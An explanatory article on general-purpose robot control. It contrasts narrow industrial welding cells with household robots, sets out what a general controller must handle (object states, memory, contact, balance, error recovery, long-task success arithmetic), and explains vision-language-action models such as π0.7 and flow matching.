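# General-purpose robot control: the capabilities it requires, its distance from narrow robots, and what that means for specified safety rules

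## What separates a narrow robot from a general-purpose one?

General-purpose robot control is the attempt to build one controller that lets a robot do many kinds of physical work, including tasks it was not trained on, in places nobody has set up for it. Most robots in use today are narrow, meaning they do a fixed set of tasks in a known setting. They do these tasks well largely because engineers have arranged the setting to suit them.

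### The control loop

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles things or positions them. "Actuated" means that it has motors or other powered parts. The controller, which researchers also call the policy, is the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into commands for those parts.

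The controller works in a loop. Sensors take a reading, the controller computes a command from it, the motors move the body, and the sensors take a new reading. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this loop for robots that work from camera images. When the world is in state s, the camera produces an observation o = f_o(s), which contains only part of the state. For example, an image shows a mug's outline but not its weight. The policy, written π(a | oⁿ, l), takes one or more observations and an instruction l in words, and gives a probability distribution over actions a. The robot carries out an action, the state becomes s′ = f_t(s, a), and the loop repeats. Because each command is based on a new reading, the robot can correct a mistake in the next step if the mistake shows up in the readings.

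The errors a robot can correct depend on what its sensors measure. ISO (2025), in a draft revision of its robotics vocabulary, distinguishes internal sensors, such as the encoder that measures a joint's angle, from external ones, such as cameras, distance sensors and force sensors. With internal sensors alone, a controller can correct an elbow that has stopped two degrees short, but it can't detect that somebody has moved the workpiece.

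An embodiment is one particular robot body, with its joints, sensors and hands or grippers. Roboticists count a body's degrees of freedom, the independent ways it can move, usually one for each joint. (ISO prefers to count "axes", because in mechanics a rigid body has at most six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for rotation.) Six joints are generally enough for an arm to bring a tool to a chosen point at a chosen angle. A hand needs many more. The five-fingered hand that Google DeepMind's robots use to tie knots and seal a ziplock bag has 22 degrees of freedom (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

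This kind of work is called manipulation, which means moving or changing objects by gripping, pushing or otherwise touching them. It leaves less room for error than moving around. Rivière and Denain point out in *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), a review of robotics for the research institute Epoch AI, that a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance in real time, as in bomb disposal or some surgery. Teleoperation is now also used to produce training examples. In Scientific American's interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says that developers usually have someone steer the robot through a task hundreds of times, then train a model on the recordings.

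The last term is the operating domain, meaning the stated tasks, places and conditions for which a robot's makers designed it and judged it safe. ISO uses a narrower term, "normal operating conditions", which covers things such as temperature, humidity and the quality of the power supply. The tasks and places matter much more than humidity for a robot that might encounter a toddler or a pan of hot oil.

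### A welding arm and its cell

Rivière and Denain's example of a narrow industrial robot is an arm made by the Japanese company FANUC that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. *High-accuracy robotic welding cell*, a data sheet from the British welding research organisation TWI, lists one FANUC welding arm as having six axes, a reach of 1,811 mm, a payload of 20 kg at the wrist and a repeatability of ±0.08 mm.

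The figure to look at is repeatability, which measures how closely the arm's positions agree when it repeats the same command. ISO defines it separately from accuracy, the gap between the commanded position and the average position reached. An arm that always stops 2 mm too far to the left is inaccurate but perfectly repeatable. If a programmer taught the job by steering the arm until the welding torch was on the seam and then storing that position, the 2 mm error does no harm, because the stored position already includes it.

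The programmer can teach the path this way, with a hand-held control unit, or work it out beforehand on a computer. Then, for each set of parts, a worker lays them in a fixture, a frame with stops and clamps that holds them in one position, and steps away. The arm follows the stored path with the torch lit. The trade magazine The Fabricator describes a turntable layout with one station for loading and another for welding. When the weld is complete, the table turns and the process repeats.

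The controller never has to find the joint during the cycle. In the common process that feeds a wire into the arc, the fixture has to hold the joint to within about half the wire's diameter either way, according to Fabricating & Metalworking's *Flexible Fixturing for Cobot Welding* (2023). For a wire 1.2 mm thick, that is 0.6 mm. The arm's own scatter takes up 0.08 mm, which leaves nearly all of the allowance for the parts and the clamps, so the engineers spend their effort there. They also clamp the parts so that no gap remains between them, because robotic welders cannot fill a gap with extra metal the way a human welder can, as Robert (2013) warned in *How to Achieve Good Part-Fit for Robotic Welding*, on the blog of the gripper maker Robotiq. The Fabricator's *Design objectives for robotic welding fixtures* favours copper over aluminium for a fixture's heat sinks, since aluminium changes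 size so much when hot that it spoils the repeatability of the parts. The Fabricator's *Welding automation gets heavy* describes the design of the entire cell as the control of variation. That seems right, because the controller no longer has to perceive any variation that the engineers remove.

People are also a source of variation, and the usual solution is to keep them out of the robot's work area while the arm moves, using a fence and a stop signal at the gate. The controller then doesn't need to recognise people or predict where they will step.

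Some of these arms do have sensors. TWI distinguishes sensors for the welding process, which measure quantities like arc voltage and wire speed, from geometrical sensors, which measure the size of a gap or how far the joint lies from the planned path. The control system can use these measurements to adjust the weld, within a procedure that engineers have already specified. What the sensors measure is also fixed in advance, and the controller still doesn't need to recognise that the object being welded is a car.

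The robot's tool, task program and fixture together limit it to welding one joint. The arm itself is more versatile. ISO's definition of an industrial robot includes the words "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", and the same kind of arm could paint with a spray gun and another program. When the product changes, somebody has to build a new fixture and teach the robot a new path. A car plant can tolerate this, but Rivière and Denain report the argument that more general robots could bring automation to smaller businesses, which cannot justify a custom assembly line.

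Factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than the year before and more than double the number seven years earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). They installed over 600,000 new ones in 2025, about 59% of them in China. IFR collects its data from nearly all suppliers, but the number in use is an estimate. Rivière and Denain say that the large majority of deployed industrial robots follow scripted or teleoperated routines, though not all are as narrow as the welding arm. Humanoids are still far rarer. About 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to a separate IFR count reported by the Bulgarian site Таралеж in *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, and some of those were used to collect training data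 rather than for production.

### Five ways to be general

A robot can be general in several ways. Gao and colleagues start from one task a controller can already do, "put carrot on plate", and change one thing at a time. They sort the changes by how each affects the controller's inputs and outputs. A change is visual if the first camera images look different, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if a controller that always succeeded would now have to move differently. A single change can be all three. The full scheme has 22 axes of variation, most of which fit under five headings: new objects, new places, new instructions, new tasks and new bodies.

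| What is new | Example | Images differ | Instruction differs | Movement must differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | a zucchini in place of the carrot | yes | yes | yes |
| Place (looks only) | a differently coloured surface | yes | no | no |
| Place (layout) | a higher work surface | yes | no | yes |
| Instruction | "put the orange object on the plate" | no | yes | no |
| Task | "rotate bottle" in place of "pick bottle" | no | yes | yes |
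| Body | a new gripper | yes | no | yes |

The changes in these rows require quite different abilities. When a surface is recoloured, the controller only has to keep doing what it did before. "Put the orange object on the plate" calls for the same movement as the original instruction, but the controller has to connect the word "orange" with the carrot. With a new gripper, the instruction stays the same but the fingers must close differently. Gao and colleagues also list changes that neither the first image nor the instruction reveals, such as a heavier or more slippery object, which require a different movement.

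Gao and colleagues tested whether robot models that handle one type of variation well also handle others well. They ran 885 trials of three openly available neural models, which take images and an instruction and output movements, on four basic tasks and 55 variations of them. The average correlation in performance was 0.84 between different types of visual change, but only 0.02 between types of variation from different categories. OpenVLA was the best of the models at picking out objects by their properties, but noticeably worse than the others at coping with visual changes. With so few models, the correlations are imprecise, and I would not rely on even the first decimal place. Still, the results don't support treating one kind of success as evidence of another.

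Deployed and demonstrated robots can be general in one respect and narrow in another. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm, handles anything from books to bags of Skittles, but it only picks and stows, from a fixed base in a zone without people. DYNA Robotics' robots have folded laundry in an office lobby, a parking lot and an exhibition hall, so the place varies but the task stays much the same. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds robot models, claims that its π0.5 tidies bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Rivière and Denain accept this as evidence of transfer to new homes and items, but add that the robot often fails on the first try.

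Controlling a new body is a separate problem. Parada, writing for Google DeepMind, calls transferring skills from one body to another "incredibly difficult" and says the company's newest on-device model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. That is quick, but the model still needs training on the new body. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* also notes that, by DeepMind's own figures, the robots remain slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks.

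A robot that can do many tasks can't necessarily take on new ones. Physical Intelligence has shown its robots doing a range of tasks, including turning a key in a lock and cleaning a greasy pan. For most of the tasks in the challenge that included the key, the company collected a little under nine hours of task-specific data, and it did not show the skill transferring to other locks. Whether such a robot is general-purpose depends on whether it could also do a job that nobody had prepared it for.

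### Autonomy is something else

ISO defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. The definition doesn't specify how many tasks, so a robot can be autonomous at one job and unable to do any other.

Food delivery is the clearest case of robots that are autonomous in the ordinary sense but still narrow. Wheeled robots have carried meals for Uber Eats in parts of Japan for nearly two years, and they only carry food within small zones. They find their own way among pedestrians at roughly 7 km/h, though they sometimes get stuck, occasionally in the middle of the road.

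A teleoperated humanoid might water the plants, fetch a parcel and wipe the table in one afternoon, including chores nobody had planned, but the versatility would come from its skilled operator. ISO classes a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device" because it lacks some of the characteristics of a robot. Videos of robots are therefore hard to interpret when it is unclear whether a person is controlling them. The company 1X has shown its $20,000 humanoid Neo watering plants, but Rivière and Denain judge that the demonstration does not appear to be autonomous. If they are right, it is evidence of what Neo's body can do, but not much evidence of what its controller can do.

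In practice, many robots work partly on their own and partly with human help. Vulcan calls for a person in the rare cases where it cannot handle an item. Loki Robotics says that its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but that many of the unusual cases required teleoperation. Nobody steers the welding arm, yet it decides almost nothing. Rivière and Denain exclude scripted machines from their count of autonomous robots for that reason, while ISO's vocabulary requires only "a degree of autonomy".

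These differences affect safety because the people who write the rules for a welding cell know beforehand what the arm will do, where, and with which tool, and they can keep other people out. The makers of a general-purpose robot know much less of this. If the robot is also autonomous, no operator is at the controls to use judgement when the rules don't cover a situation.

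## What would a general-purpose controller have to do?

Somebody might tell a robot to clear the dinner table and load the dishwasher in a kitchen it has never been in. Nobody has built a fixture for the plates or taught the robot a path, so its controller has to supply what engineers would have arranged beforehand for a welding cell.

Robots have done much of this job on video. Sunday, a Californian start-up, reports that its ACT-1 model cleared wine glasses, ceramic plates and metal utensils from a dining table, dumped the food waste, loaded the dishwasher and ran it. The company counts 68 interactions with 21 objects over more than 130 feet (40 m) of travel. Min (2025) covered the demonstration for Euronews in *Meet Memo, a home robot that can grab wine glasses*, attributing the claims to the company. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a humanoid unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four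 minutes with 61 actions and no human help, but Figure gives no success rate. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain still put kitchen cleaning in the second-lowest of their five grades, "significant limits in lab". Their version of the job includes wiping surfaces and putting things away, and no single robot had demonstrated all of it.

### Objects, their states and their names

The controller has to pick out the dishes in its camera images, including a fork under a napkin and a glass that barely shows against a white tablecloth. It also has to know each dish's condition, which the camera often can't show. A mug may hold coffee below the rim, a pan may be hot, a glass may have a crack on its far side, and the plates already in the dishwasher may be clean. These facts are part of the state s in the control loop but are missing from the observation o. The controller can look for evidence, for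 instance by moving a camera over the mug or checking whether it weighs more than an empty one. Without such checks, the robot could spill coffee on the floor or mix dirty plates with clean ones.

Rivière and Denain suspect that unfamiliar object states are harder for robots than unfamiliar rooms. They found no tests that varied the amount of food residue or how full the dishwasher was. The welding arm doesn't have this problem because the factory delivers every part in the same condition.

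The robot also has to connect the instruction with things in the room. "Clear the table" covers the plates and probably the salt, but not the candlestick or a child's drawing. A robot can move correctly and still fail, for example by putting a wooden salad bowl in the dishwasher, where the hot water will warp it. A narrow robot needs no vocabulary, since a worker starts it with a button and its program refers to stored positions. Benjie Holson, the roboticist who designed the household challenges, told Scientific American that pretraining helps a robot connect words with objects. Before any demonstration, a model trained on text and images has information about what a teapot is and that people might fill it with water.

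### Order and memory

A general-purpose controller has to put the steps of a chore in the right order. To load a dishwasher, the robot should open it before arriving with both hands full, scrape the plates before loading them, and start the machine only after the last dish is in. Holson considers ordering the steps easy compared with picking up the teapot and filling it, which is probably true of making tea. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) tested planning on longer chores, using a benchmark that leaves out low-level motor control. In experiments with GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL models, even the best systems met only 59% of the goals and completed 16% of the tasks in full. Poor motor control can't explain these failures, though newer models may well do better.

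The robot also has to keep track of the plan. When it faces the dishwasher, the table is out of view, and the current image may not show whether the detergent is already in. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, tested a model without memory. After a person had put an object into one of four drawers, the model opened the right drawer 25% of the time, the same as chance. Without recent video, a robot could get stuck washing the same plate indefinitely, because the controller had no record of how long it had been washing. Their system keeps up to 54 seconds of images to track recent movements and a short written summary of earlier steps it has finished. With both, the robot can do jobs that last up to 15 minutes.

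The summary has to leave things out. The robot did much worse when it simply stored every past subtask. In the training recordings, "pick up bowl" usually appeared once, because the human operators rarely missed. A real robot that misses three times records that subtask three times, and its controller has hardly any training on lists with such repeats.

A welding program also runs its steps in order, but the engineers wrote those steps as a list, so the arm only needs to store the current line number.

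### Contact, balance and speed

To load a dishwasher, according to Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, a robot must separate stacked plates, turn a glass over or pass it from one hand to the other, and place things in a rack that leaves only centimetres for error. Position control alone isn't enough. If a plate hits a prong of the rack 5 mm too early, a controller that only tracks the commanded position will push harder until the plate slips or breaks. The controller has to limit the force and use the contact to correct its aim. It also has to grip a glass firmly enough to hold it without crushing it.

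Robots sense force in different ways. Figure's humanoid has fingertip sensors that can detect three grams. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors. Holson explains that their controllers estimate force from camera images, which show how the rubber on the fingers or the bread under a knife deforms. Whether cameras are enough for general work is disputed. The engineers of a narrow robot can often set the force once, because the parts it handles are all equally stiff.

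A robot with legs has to balance, unlike a welding arm bolted to the floor. Lifting a heavy pot shifts the robot's centre of mass, and taking a step changes what its arms can reach. Figure describes the traditional solution as separate controllers that take turns: walk, stop, stabilise, reach, grasp, walk again. If the robot loses its balance, it can fall, possibly while carrying the pot. Catching a fall is also hazardous because the robot has to throw a leg forward very fast, so Holson prefers arms on a wheeled base. A general-purpose robot therefore doesn't necessarily need to balance on two feet, but one that does must do it all the time.

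A simple model shows how quickly a controller has to react to keep a robot upright. It treats the robot as a weight on a stiff leg, h = 1 m above the ankle. Without correction, a small lean θ₀ grows as θ₀ cosh(t/τ), with τ = √(h/g) ≈ 0.32 s, so a lean of one degree becomes more than eleven degrees after one second. A planner that takes several seconds to choose the next dish is too slow to prevent a fall.

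Helix 02 has three layers. The top layer interprets the scene and the instruction and sets goals, such as carrying the bowls to the counter. The middle layer converts camera, touch and joint readings into target positions for all the joints 200 times a second. The bottom layer, a small network with 10 million parameters, handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. A goal usually stays valid for a few seconds, so a large, slow network can set it. Models that process images have less time, and Torne and colleagues work with a limit of a few hundred milliseconds per decision.

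A drawback of this division is that Helix 02's bottom layer receives joint readings and the motion of the body, but no images. If a child reaches into the rack, only a slower layer can respond to the sight of the hand. A welding arm also has fast loops in its motors, but its movements were planned in an office weeks earlier.

### Mistakes, impossible jobs and unfamiliar machines

A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen will miss some grasps, and it has to notice each miss and try something different. Torne and colleagues tested this with chopsticks on a table of unusual height, and with fridges whose doors gave no clue which way they opened. A model without memory tended to repeat the attempt that had just failed. A model with memory learned to change its grasp height or pull the door the other way. The researchers trained it on examples in which a person corrected a failed attempt, and kept the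 failure in the model's recent images. It is worse if a robot doesn't notice the miss at all and, for example, carries an empty gripper to the dishwasher as if it held a fork.

A separate model can also check for errors. Anthropic found that newer general models are better at recognising when an action proposed by a robot's movement model will fail. Their supervision still reduces overall performance somewhat, but the strongest models help with tasks that the movement model can't do alone. In a welding cell, by contrast, engineers can list the possible faults, and the usual response is to stop and wait for a technician.

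A general-purpose controller would have to recognise, while doing a job, that the job is impossible, and then ask what to do. The dishwasher may be broken, or the roasting tin may be too big for it, in which case a bad controller would keep pushing the rack against the tin. The robot's own body can also make a job impossible. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that, for one of Holson's challenges, the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve. People at the company, rather than the controller, recognised the problem and chose an easier laundry task.

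Narrow robots such as Vulcan already call for help. Automation World's *The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival*, an opinion piece by the head of a data company, describes the inspection robot Spot stopping when conditions got worse, recording the obstruction and alerting a person. Knowing when to call for help is easier when the task has a clear definition of "done". In a kitchen, the controller also has to judge when a question is worth asking, because people won't want to be asked about every object.

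The last requirement is to learn to use an unfamiliar appliance from little data. This dishwasher might have a touch panel, a hidden latch and a third rack. A person would work out how to use it in a minute or two. A robot without this ability might press the spot where the start button was on the machine it trained with. Rivière and Denain list new appliance interfaces among the problems that remain unsolved even for the most advanced household robots.

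Physical Intelligence needed about eight hours of data to teach its robot to turn a sock inside out. A factory can spread the cost of reprogramming a narrow robot over thousands of identical cycles, but an owner is unlikely to spend eight hours steering a robot around a new dishwasher. Broad earlier training with robots reduces the amount of data each new task requires. The company's model, which had such training, succeeded in 52% of attempts on average across the challenge tasks, while an ordinary vision-language model given the same task data but no earlier robot training never succeeded.

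### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a robot has to pick up ten things from a table and put each one in a rack, which takes 20 steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single failure ruins the task, the robot succeeds with probability p²⁰. The table of results also covers 68 steps, the number of interactions in Sunday's demonstration.

| Success at each step | Whole task, 20 steps | Whole task, 68 steps |
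|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 36% | 3% |
| 99% | 82% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 93% |

A robot that looks competent at every step can therefore fail at the whole task most of the time. If the robot repairs a share r of its errors, the success rate of a step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. With p = 95% and r = 80%, that is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, and the success rate of the 20-step task rises from 36% to 82%, even though first attempts are no better. The repair rate r depends on both noticing errors and fixing them. A robot that notices 90% of its errors and can fix 90% of the ones it notices repairs 81% of them.

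The independence assumption fails in several ways. For one, errors often share a cause, such as bad light or greasy plates. Suppose a robot completes every step in half of all kitchens and 90% of steps in the other half. Its average is still 95% a step, but it finishes the 20-step job 56% of the time across all kitchens, compared with 36% in the table. In the difficult kitchens, it finishes only 12% of the time.

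Errors can also cause further errors. A plate that leans the wrong way takes up the next plate's slot, so tests that start every step from a tidy position will overstate how well the robot does on a long task. The right repair depends on what went wrong. Trying again with the same bad grasp will probably fail, and some errors, such as breaking a wine glass, can't be repaired at all.

Success rates do fall steeply in experiments with long tasks. *MOST* (2026) tested a robot model called Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in simulated kitchens. It succeeded in 78.5% of trials on single tasks and in 58% to 60% on tasks that combined several. On three household jobs whose training examples lasted 3.8 minutes on average, it failed in all 90 trials. A version with a memory for object states and finished steps raised average progress through the three jobs from 21% to 42%, but completed one of them, cleaning up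 after a meal, only once in 30 attempts. The jobs differed in more than length, so the results don't test the formula, but they suggest that losing track of the task contributed to the failures, along with movement errors.

The result also depends on what counts as a step. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* describes two minutes of tidying as "thousands of consecutive correct decisions". For most of these decisions, the next sensor reading lets the controller correct a small error before it matters. If 5,000 decisions each had an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the job instead, the robot would finish less than 1% of the time. This calculation fits larger steps better, such as getting a glass into the rack, where a failure persists unless the robot fixes it. Even then, failures differ in severity, since a robot that leaves one of 20 dishes on the table has still been useful, but not one that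 loads them all and breaks the dishwasher door.

### Moravec's paradox

Most people can clear a table without thinking, but few can solve the olympiad mathematics problems that language models now solve. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

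Moravec's explanation was that animals have had perhaps a billion years of evolution to become good at sensing and moving, so people find these things easy, whereas abstract thought is recent and feels hard. In *The Universal Robot*, he estimated that the average computer was roughly a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and controlling movement. Limited computing power was part of the reason. According to his 2000 article *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, a single image filled the memory of early computers that ran a million instructions a second, and serious analysis of it took hours.

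The part of Moravec's paradox about perception has held up poorly. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013, when researchers ran neural networks on graphics processors. The main ideas behind those networks already existed when Moravec published his book.

The essay's broader objection is that people count only some tasks. Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for both people and computers, and predicting stock prices is hard for both, but neither makes an interesting research problem. If people ignore such tasks, the rest will seem to show that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines. This is a good argument against treating the paradox as a law. Holson's challenges have a similar bias, since he deliberately chose things that robots couldn't yet do. But people put clearing the table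 on their list of chores for robots because they dislike doing it, and it is still hard for robots.

Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) contrasted humanoids that do backflips with the many robots that struggle to climb stairs or grab a glass of water. A backflip is a physical skill that is hard for people, so the distinction between thinking and moving doesn't fully explain which tasks are hard for robots. The need for feedback may explain more. Figure says that most humanoids that jump and dance replay motions planned offline, with limited feedback. Like the welding arm, a robot doing a backflip on a clear floor requires a lot of information about its own body and very little about anything else. Picking up a glass depends on where the glass is, what is in it and how slippery it is.

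Moravec's observation still holds best for handling objects. Posa (2025) writes in *Physical Learning for Robotics* that robots can't match even a toddler's dexterity. Physical Intelligence attributes the gap to a shortage of data, because people write down their mathematics but don't post instructions for how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan. The failure of its comparison model, which had no earlier robot training, fits that explanation but doesn't show that data is all that is missing.

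The paradox has done less well as a forecast. Holson expected his hardest challenges to take a year or more, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months. He has since cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He also warns that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or another sock. Sunday now claims 99% success at folding laundry in homes new to its robot, according to humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry "solved"* (2026). Three months before that claim, Ticong's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (2026) reported Stanford's estimate that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. Both figures could be right, since Stanford's covers a range of chores rather than laundry alone.

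## How do current robot models turn images and instructions into movement?

Many of the robots that fold laundry or load dishwashers run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Engineers used to write separate programs for seeing, planning and moving. A VLA learns all three from recordings, mostly of people steering robots.

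### From a chain of programs to one network

Suppose a robot has to pick up a mug. In the older design, a perception program finds the mug in the camera image and estimates its position. A planner searches for a path that takes the gripper to the handle without hitting anything, and a motion controller computes the motor commands that keep the arm on that path. Each program passes on something a person can read, such as the mug's coordinates or a list of points. But the later programs work only from what the earlier ones pass on. If the perception program places the mug 3 cm too far to the left, even a planner that works correctly will send the gripper 3 cm to the left of the handle.

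Teaching a robot new behaviours also takes a lot of work. According to *Helix*, Figure's 2025 announcement of its first VLA, a single new behaviour requires hours of expert programming or, with earlier methods of learning from recordings, thousands of demonstrations.

Google's RT-1 (2022) and RT-2 (2023) were early steps towards the present design. Google trained RT-1 from scratch but built RT-2 from a vision-language model, a network that had already learned from images and text on the web. Like other early VLAs, RT-2 produced its movements one token at a time, as a language model produces text. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) report in *π0* that such models had great difficulty with fast, dexterous work. Their own model used a different method, flow matching, to produce up to 50 commands a second. Most of Physical Intelligence's later models also use flow matching.

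### What goes into π0.7 and what comes out

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026. The network has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026).

The model takes in a text prompt, the robot's joint angles and up to four camera images, one from the front, one from each wrist and sometimes one from the rear. For each camera, it can also use up to six frames from the preceding seconds, which an image encoder compresses into the space of a single frame.

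All of this enters the backbone, a vision-language model called Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. The backbone turns the inputs into a large set of intermediate numbers rather than a list of objects or a path. A second, smaller network called the action expert, with 860 million parameters, uses those numbers to produce the movement. One advantage of the split is speed, because the action expert has to run several times for each movement, but the computer can reuse the backbone's results, which stay the same.

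During training, the backbone learns to predict a version of the movements written as tokens, and the action expert's errors don't change the backbone. Ai and colleagues consider this a more stable way to train it.

The model outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements predicted all at once. Each chunk has 50 steps and lasts one second on a robot that takes 50 commands a second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before a new chunk replaces the rest. It keeps moving while the model computes the next chunk, so training includes artificial delays of up to 12 steps, or 240 milliseconds, to make each new chunk join smoothly onto the movement in progress.

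Chunk length and processing time also limit how fast the robot can respond to what it sees. If a child reaches in just after the cameras have taken the images for one chunk, the next images come half a second later with 25 steps per chunk, and the network needs up to 127 milliseconds to process them. Unless some other system stops it, the robot carries on for about 0.6 seconds as if the hand weren't there, while a hand moving at 1 m/s travels about 60 cm.

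A small conventional program, called a PD (proportional-derivative) controller, still runs between the network and the motors. In its simplest form, it computes a joint's effort as u = k₁(q* − q) − k₂q̇, where q* is the target joint angle that the network outputs, q is the actual angle, q̇ is the joint's speed, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that engineers choose. The first term makes the joint push harder the further it is from the target, the second damps the motion, and neither depends on what the robot is holding.

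### A prompt with pictures and grades

Earlier models in the series took a short description of the task, such as "clean up the kitchen". π0.7's prompt also includes the current subtask, such as "open the fridge door". A second network with the same design generates the subtasks, or a person can supply them one at a time to coach the robot through an unfamiliar job.

Words leave out details such as how the arm should take hold of the fridge handle, so the prompt can also include subgoal images, which show what the cameras should see once the robot has made progress. A world model generates these images by predicting what the scene will look like after a step of the task. The model started as a 14-billion-parameter image generator and editor. Producing a set of images takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre chips, so the model runs in the background and makes a new set when the subtask changes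 or after four seconds.

The rest of the prompt describes how well and how fast to do the job. In Ai and colleagues' example for peeling vegetables, it gives an episode length of 8,000 steps, a quality of 5 out of 5, and "Mistake: false". It also specifies whether the network should output joint angles or gripper positions. The researchers leave out parts of the prompt at random during training so that the model can work without them. They include subgoal images in only a quarter of the examples. A picture of the outcome makes the problem easier, because the network mostly has to work out which movement connects two images.

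Training looks for the parameters that maximise

E_D [ log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t) ].

D is the set of recordings, and E_D is the average over it. The chunk a_{t:t+H} contains the actions recorded from time t over the next H steps. The observations o_{t−T:t} are the camera images and joint angles from the last T steps up to t, and C_t is the prompt. The policy π_θ, with parameters θ, gives a probability to every possible chunk. Training makes the recorded movements as probable as possible, given the observations and the prompt. The logarithm penalises the model heavily when it gives a recorded movement a very low probability. Flow matching can't compute this probability exactly, so the action expert optimises an approximate lower bound on it.

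### From noise to movement

Flow matching starts with random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a movement. To train the action expert, researchers take a recorded chunk A and random noise ε of the same size, and mix them:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε.

The number τ runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the recorded movement. The network v_θ receives the mixture and the observation o, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement by minimising

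‖v_θ(A^τ, o) − (A − ε)‖².

(Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, but the rule they use to generate movements needs the opposite sign.) To generate a movement, the model draws fresh noise and repeatedly applies

A^{τ+δ} = A^τ + δ·v_θ(A^τ, o),

where δ is the step size. Black and colleagues used ten steps, and π0.7 uses five, so δ = 0.2.

A robot with two six-joint arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers for each command, or 700 for a chunk of 50 commands. A hypothetical example with one number is enough to show the method. A cup stands between the gripper and a plate. Half of the human operators steered around it on the left, recorded as −1, and half on the right, recorded as +1. In one training example, A = +1, the noise is 0.5 and τ = 0.4. The mixture is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the network should output A minus the noise, which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

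The value 0.7 alone doesn't show which side the operator chose, so the network's best prediction is the average direction. In this example, that average has an exact formula. If x is the current value, the average recorded movement that could have produced it is m = tanh(τx/(1 − τ)²), and the best prediction is v = (m − x)/(1 − τ). Starting from a noise value of 0.5, a perfectly trained network would proceed as follows.

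| τ | Current value x | Average movement m | Direction v | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.12 | −0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 1.29 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.02 | 1.00 |

At first both sides are equally likely, and the value drifts towards the middle. By the fourth step, the right-hand side is much more likely, and the value moves to +1. If the noise had been −0.5, the same steps would have ended at −1. The noise determines which way the robot goes around the cup. A network that had to give a single answer with the smallest average squared error would output 0, and the robot would hit the cup.

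*ACG* (2025), a paper on making these movements smoother, credits flow matching with capturing this kind of variety in human demonstrations. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Figure trained the original Helix with an ordinary regression loss, which trains a network to produce a single answer, and still reported that its robots could pick up thousands of unfamiliar objects. Perhaps the choice between left and right comes up less often when the network's input shows where the arm already is.

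Flow matching also takes time, because the action expert has to run once per step. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the robot's most recent actions instead of noise. This seems sensible, because a robot's next movement usually resembles its last one.

### Why failed demonstrations are useful

Imitation normally requires good demonstrations. If 60 out of 100 recordings show a careful fold and 40 a sloppy one, a model that imitates them all will fold sloppily about 40% of the time. Developers can discard the 40, but they then lose a lot of data about how cloth moves, including in situations that only arise after a mistake, such as when a shirt has slid halfway off the table. Black and colleagues likewise note that high-quality data alone rarely shows how to recover from mistakes.

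Ai and colleagues keep the poor recordings and label them. People score each attempt's quality from 1 to 5 and mark the segments in which the robot made a mistake. The speed label comes from the length of the recording. The model learns different movements for different labels. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed near that of the fastest 15% of recordings. A failed attempt can still contribute good examples, because the mistake label applies only to the segment where something went wrong.

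The researchers tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the human recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%, each time with and without the labels. The models with labels kept improving as recordings were added, even though the average quality of the recordings fell. Without labels, extra data could make the model worse. The comparison covers one kind of task and comes from the company that built the model, but it is well designed because each pair of models used the same recordings.

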